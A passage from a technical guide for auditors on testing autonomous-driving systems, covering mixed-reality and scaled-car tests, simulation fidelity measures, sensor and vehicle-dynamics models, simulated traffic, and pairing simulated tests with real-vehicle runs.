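| Real rain | 1.0 s | 5.5 | 31.4 m | Fail |

The auditor must therefore add up the worst results for each part or run some tests with everything real at once.

#### "Recognises a child behind a parked van"

Perception must be real in this test. Actuation matters much less, so a human can drive the car past the scene while the auditor records when the system first reports the child. Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual tests permits idealised perception within its set procedure, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues' review. That may suit a claim about braking, but here it would assume that the system detects the child, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

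The obvious setup is a real van and a child-sized dummy on a track. Because the dummy is itself a model of a child, the auditor should check that the network detects the dummy about as readily as real children, for example with recordings made from a stationary car.

Mixed reality allows more variation in the child's size, clothing and movement, but hiding a virtual child behind a real van is difficult. In the model-car experiment, the mixing program lays virtual objects on top of the camera picture. If an auditor used that method unchanged, the child would appear in front of the van, and the system would get credit for seeing a child the van should have hidden. The depth sensor would still show the van, because the program keeps the shorter of the real and virtual distances. To hide the child properly, the simulator needs an accurate outline of the van so that it can remove the part of the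 child behind it.

If that outline is off by 10 centimetres, the child can come into view a metre earlier or later in the car's approach. A child walking at 1.4 metres a second takes 0.07 seconds to cover 10 centimetres, and the car travels a metre in that time.

The French research institute Inria and the test-track operator Transpolis tried this kind of scene for PRISSMA. *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment* (Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues) lists five augmented-reality scenarios on a track, including one in which a hidden pedestrian crosses the road. The team also ran that scenario with a physical pedestrian target, which is the separate check the rule requires.

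### What scaled-down cars can stand in for

Model cars such as the one in the mixed-reality experiment have real cameras, motors and steering, and a crash costs little. They are useful for checking that a test loop works, comparing test setups and finding out whether a change in the images alters the driving. The rule excludes them as evidence for most claims about a full-size car, because a model car has different tyres, weight and brakes, and its sensors may have a much shorter range. The depth sensor in the experiment reached only 5 metres.

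Reaction time does not shrink with the car either. In a one-tenth-scale version of the pedestrian test, the pedestrian steps out 3 metres ahead of the car. If the small car brakes as hard as a full-size one, its speed must fall by the square root of ten, from 50 to about 16 km/h, for its braking distance to shrink tenfold as well. The time available before braking then falls by the same factor, from 1.17 to 0.37 seconds. Software fast enough for the real car could fail the scaled test, while a test at walking pace would be far too easy.

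Nine of the studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review used small vehicles or robots, but only one investigated whether such a vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one.

### Why practitioners move between setups

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. Eight described testing at several levels, from pure models to whole vehicles. They choose a setup based on the evidence they need, and often return to an earlier one when the software or scenarios change.

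Simulated tests are cheaper, faster and safer than real ones. But a researcher at a Swedish vehicle manufacturer said that software simulation, though enough for some functions, cannot expose hardware failures or delays. An engineer in Britain described a problem specific to learned components. A network can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it to fit the vehicle's computer, so a pass in simulation with the original network may not apply to the version in the car. An auditor should ask which version ran in each test.

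Testing with real vehicles has its own problems. A tester at a German service provider said that fitting a vehicle with cameras, positioning equipment and signal recorders can take considerable engineering work before the first test. A tester in China described critical failures that appear only occasionally and do not recur under the same conditions. None of the interviewees had a general solution for such failures.

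Seven of the nine came from the researchers' network or earlier industry contacts, and the researchers did not observe the tests. The interviews are good evidence of why engineers switch setups, but not of how often they do so or how well it works.

### How PRISSMA divided the work

PRISSMA, which ran from 2021 to 2024, had separate teams for simulation, track tests, open-road tests and the audit of the manufacturer's documents and safety management. It took this division from a United Nations test method, which also includes monitoring after release. In Régnier and colleagues' scheme, track tests cover lane keeping, lane changes, collision avoidance and reactions to vehicles cutting in, while open-road tests cover parking and responses to road layouts and national traffic rules.

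Their first case was an automated urban shuttle. In principle it was to run at up to 50 km/h, day and night and in all weather, although they expected trials on open roads to run at perhaps 20 km/h. For a trial called Paris2Connect, the plan covered junctions, pedestrian crossings and obstacle avoidance. It left out roundabouts, U-turns and merging because the test track had none. Yet Marliere and colleagues mention a roundabout on the Paris route. An auditor should not leave a manoeuvre untested just because the track has no place for it. The auditor can test the roundabout in simulation and then on the road, or require the shuttle to avoid it.

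Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues, in *Proofs-of-Concept Final Report*, describe a related trial of an automated service to bus stops, using a Renault Zoe, a small electric car, in place of a shuttle. The team built virtual copies of the car, its sensors and the test track so that they could run the service both in simulation and on the real track. The components under test included networks that detect objects and lane markings.

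UTAC's track tests also used cars: a Volkswagen Golf, a robotaxi prototype from the supplier Valeo and a Renault Zoe with experimental software. In ten identical runs towards a cyclist, one car avoided a collision every time. By the formula for failure-free runs, that rules out only failure rates above about 26%. When UTAC varied details such as speed and angle, one series of ten runs included one collision or driver intervention, and another included two. The summary tables still mark both series as successful, so an auditor should ask for the results of each run.

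UTAC also tried a scenario in which a child steps out from behind an obstruction. The car collided in both preliminary runs, and UTAC dropped the scenario from the measured tests as not relevant to that car. Dropping it may be fair if the function was never meant to react to crossing pedestrians. But the audit report should state this limit and keep the two failures on record, or readers will see only the tests the car could pass.

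*POC Implementation in Real Conditions*, by Jonville, Maisonobe and colleagues, applies PRISSMA's evaluation method to existing prototypes on the open road. The project divided the Paris route, a 3-kilometre loop between three railway stations, into 50 sections. Buses, emergency vehicles, deliveries and cyclists made the route realistic but hard to control, and the team had to search for sections with suitable equipment and data.

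The document audit needs far less equipment. Marliere and colleagues allow two people three to four days for the examination, after one or two days of preparation. The auditors check whether the developers identified the hazards and chose scenarios that cover them, which no number of test runs can establish. Test runs show whether the car behaves as documented.

PRISSMA lets the manufacturer decide how many tests of each type to run. An independent auditor should not accept those numbers without a justification, because a manufacturer could choose many cheap simulations and only a few of the track tests that might contradict them.

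## Building the simulation and checking its models against measurements

A simulated pedestrian test uses models in place of the real street, the sensors' input, the car's motion and the behaviour of other road users. Each model can be wrong in its own way, so an auditor checks each one against measurements before trusting a verdict from the whole simulation. Engineers also use measurements to tune their models, for example by adjusting tyre grip until the simulated car brakes like the real one. The auditor has to use other measurements for the check, because a tuned model will usually reproduce the ones it was tuned on.

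### Three levels of comparison

After recording a street with real sensors and simulating the same scene, an auditor can compare the raw signals, the objects that a detector finds in them, or the statistics of many scenes.

For camera images, a common signal measure is structural similarity (SSIM). It compares a small patch x of one image with the matching patch y of the other:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

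Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. For LiDAR, which produces a cloud of points, the usual measure is Chamfer distance. To compute it, a program finds the nearest simulated point to each real point and averages the distances, then finds the nearest real point to each simulated point and averages those distances, and adds the two averages.

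Such averages can be small even when the simulator omits a small object that matters. Suppose a real scan has 100,000 points, 100 of them on a pedestrian, and the simulator leaves out the pedestrian but gets everything else exactly right. If the 100 points lie 0.5 metres on average from the nearest simulated point, the Chamfer distance is 100 × 0.5 / 100,000 = 0.0005 metres, or half a millimetre.

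Running the same detector on both scans would expose the error. The auditor calculates precision (the share of reported objects that really exist) and recall (the share of existing objects that the detector reports) for the real and the simulated data, then takes the difference. The comparison should go object by object, because the totals can match even when the detector misses different objects. If it misses ten of 100 pedestrians in the real images and ten others of the same 100 in the simulated images, recall is 90% in both, but the results differ for 20 people.

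At the level of distributions, the auditor compares how a quantity varies over many runs. Let F(x) be the share of real runs in which the quantity is at most x, and G(x) the same share for simulated runs. The area between the two cumulative curves is

A = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The area has the same unit as the quantity, and it is zero when the distributions match. With equal numbers of runs, it equals the average difference between the two lists after sorting. Take these invented distances, in metres, at which a car first detects a pedestrian:

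| Scene | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 | 36 |
| Simulated | 36 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 28 |

Both lists contain the same five numbers, so the area is zero. But the simulation is wrong by an average of 4.8 metres per scene, and it makes the hardest scene look like the easiest.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a similar measure for images. As *FaithFusion* (2025) explains, a program passes real and simulated images through an image-recognition network, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each set of the network's internal features and calculates the distance between the two distributions. A lower FID is better. FID needs no matching pairs of images, so researchers often use it for viewpoints that have no real photograph.

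### Scenes built by hand

The oldest method uses a game engine. Designers model the road, buildings and vehicles as surfaces with colours and textures, and the engine calculates how light falls on them. CARLA, an open-source simulator of this kind, was the most common platform in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, with 45 of the 235 studies. In *Development of a High-Fidelity Simulation of Silesia Ring with ROS 2 Integration*, Krecht (2026) rebuilt a racing circuit in the Unity engine with accurate dimensions, gave the virtual car the same sensors as the real one and validated the model with data from real vehicle tests.

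A hand-built scene lets the auditor put the camera anywhere and gives the exact position of every object. The auditor can easily check its geometry against a survey of the real site. The weak point is appearance, and *ViSE* (2025) describes a large difference between game-engine images and real ones, as well as the manual labour of building each scene. Variety is also limited. For example, a library of ten pedestrian figures cannot cover the range of clothing in a requirement, however realistic each figure looks. To check appearance, the auditor can photograph the real site, render the same view and compare what the perception network detects in the two images.

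### Scenes reconstructed from a drive

A reconstruction starts from a real drive past the scene. One technique, the neural radiance field (NeRF), uses a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour c and a density σ. To draw a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera, samples points along it at intervals δ and adds up their colours:

C = Σ Tᵢ (1 − exp(−σᵢδᵢ)) cᵢ

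Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past the points in front of point i. Training adjusts the network until the pixels match the recorded images. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with very many small, coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids, which the program projects onto the image and blends in order of distance. This method is usually much faster.

Either method can produce images that look almost like photographs from the recorded path but get worse away from it, because the training images show the street only from that path. Some surfaces never appear in them, such as the far side of a parked van. Depth can also be wrong without the error being visible from the path. Suppose a traffic sign stands 20 metres ahead and the reconstruction places it 22 metres ahead on the same line of sight, slightly enlarged. The two look identical from the recorded camera position, but if the tested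 car moves 3 metres sideways, the reconstructed sign appears about 27 centimetres out of place. Images from further along the drive help determine the depth, but they help least with objects straight ahead, whose direction hardly changes as the car approaches. The error therefore grows when the car swerves around a pedestrian, which is when the auditor most needs an accurate image.

These views are hard to check because no real image exists from the shifted viewpoint, as *PRG-Fusion* (2026) points out. Researchers instead project the known positions of vehicles and lane markings into the new view, run a detector on the rendered image and calculate the overlap between the projected and detected regions, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. *SymDrive* (2025) compares several methods at a sideways shift of 3 metres. A plain Gaussian-splatting method had a vehicle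 overlap of 0.498 and an FID of 131, while SymDrive reached 0.582 and 75. One version of ReconDreamer++ had a better FID than SymDrive, at 72, but a lower overlap, at 0.572.

At 6 metres, improvements in the two measures can differ even more. *ReconDreamer#* (2026) presents a successor to ReconDreamer++ that cut FID by 29%, from 188 to 134, but raised vehicle overlap only from 0.268 to 0.277. As a group, the images had become much more like real photographs, but the cars in them were hardly any closer to the right places.

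*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a dataset with precise maps and uses the mapped traffic signs to test rendered views shifted by 1, 2 and 3 metres to either side. The test is meant to catch small distortions of shape that can affect perception but that image measures often miss. A program works out which signs should be visible, and a detector looks for them in the rendered image. The detector's recall on the original photograph serves as a reference. A method based on reconstructed geometry did much better than one that generated the new view as video.

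The strongest check is to build the scene from one real drive and compare its views with images from a second real drive in a neighbouring lane. The RealADSim challenge, which *ViSE* entered, supplies repeated drives for this purpose. A test on frames held out from the same drive is much easier to pass. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports such a test on eight scenes, holding out alternate frames from recordings made at ten frames per second. At 50 km/h, neighbouring frames are only 1.4 metres apart and lie on the same path. The paper also compares a driving model's performance on real and synthetic images, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

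### AlpaSim

AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, runs such reconstructions in a closed loop. According to NVIDIA, separate programs run the driving software, draw the images, move the traffic, control the car and calculate its physics, so a laboratory can replace one without rebuilding the rest. The simulator came with about 900 reconstructed 20-second scenes. Users can also add artificial delays, which an auditor needs in order to match the real camera's delay.

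*OpenLongTail* (2026) explains that AlpaSim keeps two descriptions of each scene. The neural reconstruction supplies the camera images, while a ground mesh and map layers are used to detect collisions and off-road driving. This separation makes scoring more reliable, but the two descriptions must be checked for alignment, because if the kerb in the images lies 30 centimetres from the kerb in the map, a car that steers correctly by the images can still fail.

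As evidence of realism, NVIDIA reports that adding AlpaSim runs to real driving data reduced the variance of key real-world measures by up to 83%. The size of the reduction depends on how closely simulated and real results correlate, so it is useful evidence about the simulator as a whole. It does not show which scenes are simulated inaccurately, and 83% is the best case.

### Scenes generated by a world model

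A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what comes next. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that generates camera video for AlpaSim after training on about 21,000 hours of driving. It starts from a single image. At each step it receives a text description of the weather and light, a line drawing of the lanes with a box for each road user, and its memory of earlier frames. The simulator moves the boxes and the viewpoint according to the car's actions, and the world model generates the video frame to match.

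This method can produce things that a reconstruction handles badly, such as a snowstorm, a walking pedestrian's legs or a mattress on a car roof. But a box does not specify what the object looks like, and nothing specifies most of the background. The network fills these gaps with whatever its training makes likely, so it can draw a pedestrian who has no box or omit one who has a box. AlpaSim scores collisions from its own record of positions, so a car that brakes for an invented pedestrian may be wrongly flagged, and a car that drives through an invented pedestrian may pass.

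When the NVIDIA team painted an unusual object into the first image without giving it a box, the video often showed visual errors and inconsistent motion. They trained a variant of the model with some of the boxes removed so that it would infer such an object's motion from the images. This makes rare obstacles easier to add, but the auditor has no box for checking collisions with them.

The team checked the video in two ways. Fréchet video distance, a counterpart of FID for video, compares generated and real clips. Ready-made detectors then look for the vehicles and lane lines that the network should have drawn:

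| Version | Video distance (lower is better) | Vehicle detection (0 to 1) | Lane detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | 24.8 | 0.400 | 0.828 |
| Final model with a faster image decoder | 45.4 | 0.376 | 0.813 |
| Earlier training stage | 31.7 | 0.221 | 0.775 |

The earlier stage is clearly better than the version with the fast decoder by video distance, but the detector's score for vehicles is 41% lower on the earlier stage's video. An auditor who chose between the two by video distance would pick the wrong one for testing whether the car sees other vehicles. The table also lacks the detectors' scores on the matching real video, so readers can use it to rank the versions but not to tell how far the best one is from reality.

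Errors also build up because each new frame depends on earlier generated ones. In 20-second runs, the video distance rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, even with a training method designed to limit this. The auditor should therefore check the end of a run separately, especially if the dangerous event happens there.

A less obvious problem is that OmniDreams produces frames in batches, with 8 frames per batch for one camera and 16 for four. AlpaSim commits the car and the other road users to their planned paths until the next batch. At 30 frames a second, 16 frames last 0.53 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres. The car in the pedestrian example has only 0.17 seconds to spare, so the wait between batches alone could make it fail.

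Developers also combine the two techniques. A version of OmniDreams repairs the blur, gaps and ghost images in reconstructed scenes. The repaired picture looks better, but the network fills in details that the original drive did not record, and these may be wrong. An auditor should therefore repeat the sign and vehicle checks after the repair.

Waymo has announced a world model that generates data for several sensors together. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that checks on such models should cover new viewpoints, the reactions of road users, consistency over time and agreement between sensors. A virtual pedestrian who appears in the camera image a metre from the matching LiDAR points could cause errors in a system that would handle a real pedestrian correctly.

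### Lidar and radar

A LiDAR model sends out virtual rays, finds the first surface each one hits and calculates how much light returns. For a surface of reflectivity ρ at distance d that fills the beam, the returning power is proportional to

ρ × exp(−2αd) / d²

where α describes how strongly the air absorbs and scatters the light. The factor 2 is there because the light travels out and back. In clear air, α is close to zero. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, it is about 0.03 per metre. A LiDAR that can just detect a dark object at 100 metres in clear air would then detect it only up to about 35 metres. A crude fog model that deletes the same share of points at every distance would get this wrong, since it leaves too many distant points and too few near ones. Droplets also reflect light themselves and create false points close to the car.

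To check the model, engineers measure targets of known reflectivity at known distances and compare the number, position and brightness of the returned points. Weather effects must be measured separately. Three studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review used chambers with artificial rain, fog or spray, and another took measurements outdoors on a test track. Artificial rain makes the test repeatable, but its drops may differ in size from those of natural rain, so the auditor should ask whether anyone measured the drop sizes.

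Radar uses radio waves a few millimetres long, and fog affects it much less. The returning power is proportional to s / d⁴, where s describes how strongly the object reflects and d is its distance. If a pedestrian reflects a hundredth as much as a car, the radar's detection range for the pedestrian is shorter by a factor of 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. Reflections off other surfaces are the hardest part to model. A guard rail can act as a mirror and make the radar report a vehicle where there is none. A simulator that returns one clean point per object will miss these false detections, and a system tested on it may drive more smoothly in simulation than on the road. Of the 28 studies in the review that modelled the physics of sensors, 14 dealt with LiDAR and only five with radar.

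### The car's motion

The simplest common model of a moving car is the kinematic bicycle model. It treats each pair of wheels as one wheel and assumes that the tyres never slip sideways. For speed v, heading ψ and front-wheel steering angle δ, with distances f and r from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles, the car moves according to

β = arctan(r × tan δ / (f + r))

dx/dt = v cos(ψ + β), dy/dt = v sin(ψ + β), dψ/dt = (v / r) sin β

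β is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it is moving. An engineer can measure f and r directly. A dynamic model adds the car's mass, its resistance to turning and the forces on its tyres. *BayesRace* (2020) notes that identifying the tyre, drivetrain and friction parameters takes several tests.

#### When the simple model is good enough

Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, in *Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design*, compared the two with measurements from a Hyundai saloon on a winding test track, at an average of 50 km/h. They started each model from a measured state, fed it the recorded steering and acceleration, and compared its predicted positions with the real ones. The table gives the average errors:

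| Model and calculation step | After 0.2 s | After 0.4 s | After 0.6 s | After 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic, 100 ms | 0.08 m | 0.16 m | 0.27 m | 0.40 m |
| Kinematic, 200 ms | 0.07 m | 0.14 m | 0.22 m | 0.33 m |
| Dynamic, 100 ms | 0.07 m | 0.13 m | 0.20 m | 0.27 m |
| Dynamic, 200 ms | 0.08 m | 0.15 m | 0.23 m | 0.31 m |

With a calculation step of 200 milliseconds, the kinematic model was nearly as accurate as the dynamic one. A finer step made the kinematic model less accurate. The real car's front tyres slip in a bend, so the car turns more widely than the kinematic model predicts. A coarse step widens the predicted turn, which partly offsets this error.

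The researchers then built a controller around the kinematic model. It followed the track with an average error of 0.26 metres at 70% of a human driver's speed, and 0.58 metres at full speed. They did not drive the track with a controller based on the dynamic model, so they compared the two models directly only on their predictions.

The model's limits appeared on a snaking path, where the average error rose from 0.41 metres at 10 metres per second to 1.08 metres at 15. The path's geometry implies that peak sideways acceleration rose from about 1.6 to 3.6 metres per second squared. *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control* (2020) cites a rule that the kinematic model becomes very inaccurate when sideways acceleration exceeds half the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the limit is 4.4 metres per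 second squared, which a car at 50 km/h reaches in a bend with a radius of 44 metres. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.5, the limit is lower, and the car reaches it in a bend with a radius of 79 metres. An emergency swerve can easily exceed either limit.

Dynamic models can fail at very low speed, where many tyre formulas divide by a number close to zero. The racing controller in *Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) therefore uses kinematic equations up to 8 metres per second and blends into a dynamic model above that.

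None of this justifies using a kinematic model in the simulator itself. A controller measures the real car's position many times a second and corrects its mistakes. In a simulator, the motion model determines where the car is, and no measurement corrects it during the run.

#### What happens when the simulator is too simple

Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, using data from an automated race car that reached 267 km/h at Monza. They simulated the same lap with the same control software, first with a detailed model and then with simplified ones, and compared how far the car strayed from its intended path. Including tests at other speeds, the study covers more than 550 runs.

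The detailed model's average for the largest sideways error was within about 0.1 metres of the real value. A model with one wheel per axle and another with simplified tyre forces were off by 0.3 to 0.4 metres, or more than 40%. Nearly all the models tended to predict smaller errors than the real car made, which leads to false confidence. The detailed model's good result calls for some caution, because the researchers fitted its unknown tyre and suspension values to recorded data from the car and compared it with a single real lap.

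Correct parameter values mattered more than a detailed model. Near the limits of grip, reducing tyre grip by 10% changed the car's behaviour over 18 times as much as any of the simplifications did. Ignoring the delay in the steering and other actuators distorted the results even in gentle driving. For a city car, the same omission could change the result of the pedestrian test, because if the real brakes took 0.2 seconds longer to act than the simulated ones, the delay would exceed the 0.17-second margin.

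For an ordinary car, the basic checks are full braking from several speeds, driving in a steady circle, a sudden steering input and a lane change, each on the road surface named in the requirement. The auditor compares the car's measured delay, deceleration and path with the model's predictions, and leaves some of the manoeuvres out when tuning the model.

### Other road users

The easiest way to move the other road users in the simulation is to replay a recording. Their behaviour is real, and it is consistent with the tested car's behaviour as long as that car does what the recorded car did. If the tested car does something else, the other road users still repeat their recorded movements and don't react to it.

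Suppose the recorded driver kept going at 50 km/h with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The tested car detects a child near the kerb and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. A real driver behind would brake too, but the replayed car stays at 50 km/h. It hits the tested car 3.7 seconds later at a relative speed of 39 km/h, and the simulator records a collision caused by careful driving.

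Replay can also hide a failure. If a recorded pedestrian waited at a crossing because the human driver did not slow down, the replayed pedestrian will still wait when the tested car does slow down. A real pedestrian might step out, and the test does not show how the car would respond.

Replay is still common. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a driving system adapted from Openpilot, the software in UTAC's vehicle-in-the-loop test. Its results on one track of a 2026 AlpaSim competition come from scenes in which the other road users replay the log. The collision figures in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* show why an auditor should ask about replay. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 driving model had a collision rate of 6.9% in AlpaSim, and rear collisions accounted for 5.3 percentage points of it. Either following cars that do not react or a driving model that brakes without good reason would produce such a pattern. An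 auditor can tell the two apart by rerunning the same scenes with following cars that brake.

Reactive agents adjust to the tested car. The simplest speed up towards a desired speed and brake when the gap ahead becomes too short. Others are neural networks that learn from recorded traffic. Either kind can create false confidence in the tested car by always making room for it, or cause false alarms by never doing so. A learned agent may also behave strangely in near-collisions, which matter to an auditor, because they are rare in recordings.

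The auditor can compare the distributions of speeds, gaps and braking in simulated and real traffic, for example by measuring the area between their cumulative curves. Simulated drivers may keep the right mix of gaps and still react too late, so the auditor should also collect real cases in which a car ahead braked, and compare how soon and how hard the real and simulated following drivers responded.

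The distance between an agent's path and the recorded one is a poor test because it penalises safe alternatives, as open-loop path errors do. In an example from KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), the recorded car drives at 100 km/h. An agent that stays in lane at 70 km/h has an average distance error of 18.75 metres, while one that swerves 1.8 metres to the right and off the road has an error of only 0.90 metres.

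### What researchers have checked

Lambertenghi and colleagues' review shows that the evidence is uneven. It covers only peer-reviewed studies published since 2018, so it leaves out most unpublished industrial work. Of its 235 studies, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the reality gap, and the other 56 only measured it. Eighty-four studies dealt only with perception, 21 only with the car's own actuation, and 15 only with the behaviour of traffic participants.

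Studies used the four families of measures just as unevenly. Sensor or perception measures appeared in 107 studies, driving behaviour in 96, vehicle dynamics in 37 and safety outcomes such as collisions in 34. Of the 61 studies that used more than one family, only nine used at least three, and three of those used all four. Sixteen studies had no substantive evaluation.

No study had localisation as its main subject, although seven included it among their research targets. Many simulators give the driving software its exact position, but real position measurements contain errors. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, the standard error of the measured position was 2 centimetres in the equipment's best mode and 40 centimetres in another, depending on the satellites and the radio link to a base station. A car that keeps to its lane when given its exact position may not do so with an error of 40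 centimetres. The auditor should record position errors on the actual route, including how long they last, and add them to the simulation. These errors also limit the checks on other models, because position measurements accurate only to within 40 centimetres cannot confirm that a motion model is accurate to within 10 centimetres.

### When more fidelity is worth paying for

*Reticulating Splines*, a lecture post on control theory, argues that nobody knows in advance how accurate a simulation has to be. In a closed loop, models that behave almost identically on fixed inputs can behave very differently, and very different models can behave alike. A model has to be right in certain places, but it is usually impossible to know beforehand which ones.

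For closed-loop tests, the simulator in *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) predicts the driving network's internal representation of the next scene, rather than an image of it, and passes that representation directly to the network's later stages. This saves the computation needed to render images and process them again. But the test bypasses the part of the network that turns images into that representation, so it cannot support a claim that the car detects a pedestrian. It also needs access to the inside of the network, which a developer may refuse.

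For a given claim, an auditor can find out where accuracy matters by varying the uncertain values and watching the verdict. In the pedestrian example, suppose the car starts to brake after 1.0 seconds, give or take 0.1, and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, give or take 0.5:

| Start of braking | Deceleration (m/s²) | Stopping distance | Verdict at 30 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 7.0 | 27.7 m | Pass |
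| 1.1 s | 7.0 | 29.1 m | Pass |
| 1.0 s | 6.5 | 28.7 m | Pass |
| 1.1 s | 6.5 | 30.1 m | Fail |

Neither error alone changes the verdict, but the two together do, as with the separate wet-track and rain tests. A more detailed suspension model or a more realistic sky would help only if it narrowed one of these two ranges. Brake tests on the real car would probably narrow the deceleration range. If they showed that the deceleration lies between 6.8 and 7.2, the car would stop after 29.5 metres in the worst case, and the simulated pass would stand.

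## Repeating simulated tests on a real vehicle and comparing the outcomes

Even a simulation with well-checked models only predicts what a real car will do. To test a prediction, the auditor runs the same scenario in simulation and on a real vehicle, which is called a paired test. Real runs are scarce, so the auditor has to choose the pairs carefully, match their conditions and avoid mistaking random variation for a reality gap.

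In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) carried out the whole procedure with a full-size car. The car, a Lincoln saloon, ran Baidu's Apollo 3.5 driving software, which dates from January 2019. It turned right at a junction on a Californian test track while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, paused partway and continued. About eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

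### Searching the simulation for failures

A search for failures needs a scenario with adjustable values and a measurable definition of failure. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) distinguishes four levels of scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian hesitates while crossing". An abstract scenario puts this description in a form a computer can process, a logical scenario adds ranges of values, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

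Formal scenario languages let an auditor write the ranges once and leave a program to generate the concrete tests. Fremont and colleagues used one called Scenic. Their pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 metres and then hesitated for 1 to 3 seconds. They wrote the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

G (distance > 2.5 m)

G means "at every moment", and the distance is measured between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre. For each run, the program also recorded a margin, which is the smallest distance minus 2.5 metres. A run fails if its margin is negative.

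The simplest search is random sampling. Fremont and colleagues drew 1,294 tests at random from the ranges, and 2% of them failed. If 2% of all possible tests fail, the formula for failure-free miles gives 149 random tests a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The auditor needs almost 30,000 tests for the same chance of finding a failure that occurs in one test in 10,000.

Optimisation can find rare failures in fewer runs. The program keeps the tests with the smallest margins, changes their values slightly and runs the new versions. In the pedestrian example, the car is travelling at 50 km/h and needs 27.7 metres to stop. It has 12.3 metres to spare if the pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, and 7.3 metres to spare at 35 metres. The search therefore moves the pedestrian closer until the car no longer stops in time.

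Fremont and colleagues found no simple relation between their three values and the failures. In such a case, an optimiser can settle in one region and miss failures elsewhere. It may also gather tests that fail only because of a simulator error. Because the optimiser deliberately looks for failures, the share of its tests that fail can't be used to estimate how common failures are, whereas random sampling does provide such an estimate within the chosen ranges.

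### Choosing which tests to repeat

Each paired test belongs in one of four cells:

| | Real pass | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated pass** | Agreement | False confidence |
| **Simulated failure** | False alarm | Agreement |

Repeating only the simulated failures on a real car can't reveal tests that pass in simulation but would fail in reality. Suppose 1,000 simulated tests produce 20 failures and 980 passes, and 5% of the passes would fail on a real car. The auditor would miss those 49 failures, more than twice the number of simulated failures, even after repeating all 20. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the passes are false, the auditor would have to repeat 59 randomly chosen passes and see no failures.

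Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests of three kinds and ran each several times:

| Simulated result | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Pass, with similar tests that failed | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Pass, with only passes around it | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated failures recurred in 62.5% of track runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The simulated passes held in 93.3%.

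The one exception shows why it is useful to repeat passes that resemble failed tests, as well as the narrowest passes. In simulation, the car never came closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian in that test, the second-widest distance of the seven. On the track, one of three runs brought it to within 1.94 metres. The researchers had included the test because others with similar values had failed.

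A network's uncertainty can also help identify which tests passed in simulation may fail on a physical car. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three steering networks in simulation and on a model car one sixteenth of full size. To measure uncertainty, they ran a network repeatedly on the same image while randomly switching off some of its units, and recorded how much the steering angle varied. They divided 86 tests that the networks had passed in simulation by each network's median uncertainty. Of the 42 tests with higher uncertainty, 21 failed when repeated on the model car, compared with four of the other 44.

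Repeating about half the passes would have found 21 of the 25 real failures. The researchers give the miss rate as 5%, but that is the four missed failures divided by all 86 tests. As a share of the 25 real failures, it is 16%. The method also requires access to the network's internals.

An auditor should also avoid repeating tests that are nearly identical to each other. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, place simulated tests on a two-dimensional map according to the features that most affect the outcome, so that similar tests lie close together. Choosing tests to repeat from different parts of such a map gives more variety. But the map is based on simulated outcomes, so it may leave out a feature that matters only on a real road.

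A sensible selection of tests to repeat includes at least one of each kind of simulated failure, some passes that came close to failing, some tests with high uncertainty and some chosen at random. The random tests guard against mistakes in the other criteria. The auditor should record how likely each test was to be chosen, because any later estimate of the overall failure rate depends on it.

### Matching the conditions

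The simulated test and its real-world repeat need the same software version, network weights, starting position and rule for calculating the verdict. The movements of other road users must also match, and small timing errors can matter. In the pedestrian example, the car stops with 2.3 metres to spare. If the dummy steps out 0.2 seconds late, the car is already 2.8 metres closer and hits it. The auditor may then record false confidence when the fault is in the trigger.

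In tests by Fremont and colleagues, the platform that pulled the dummy could not start automatically when the car reached a set distance. They redefined the scenario so that the dummy started a set time after the car moved off, and someone started it by hand at the end of a countdown. They also left out a group of simulated failures with long delays because the equipment made them hard to stage. An auditor should list failures left out for this reason as untested.

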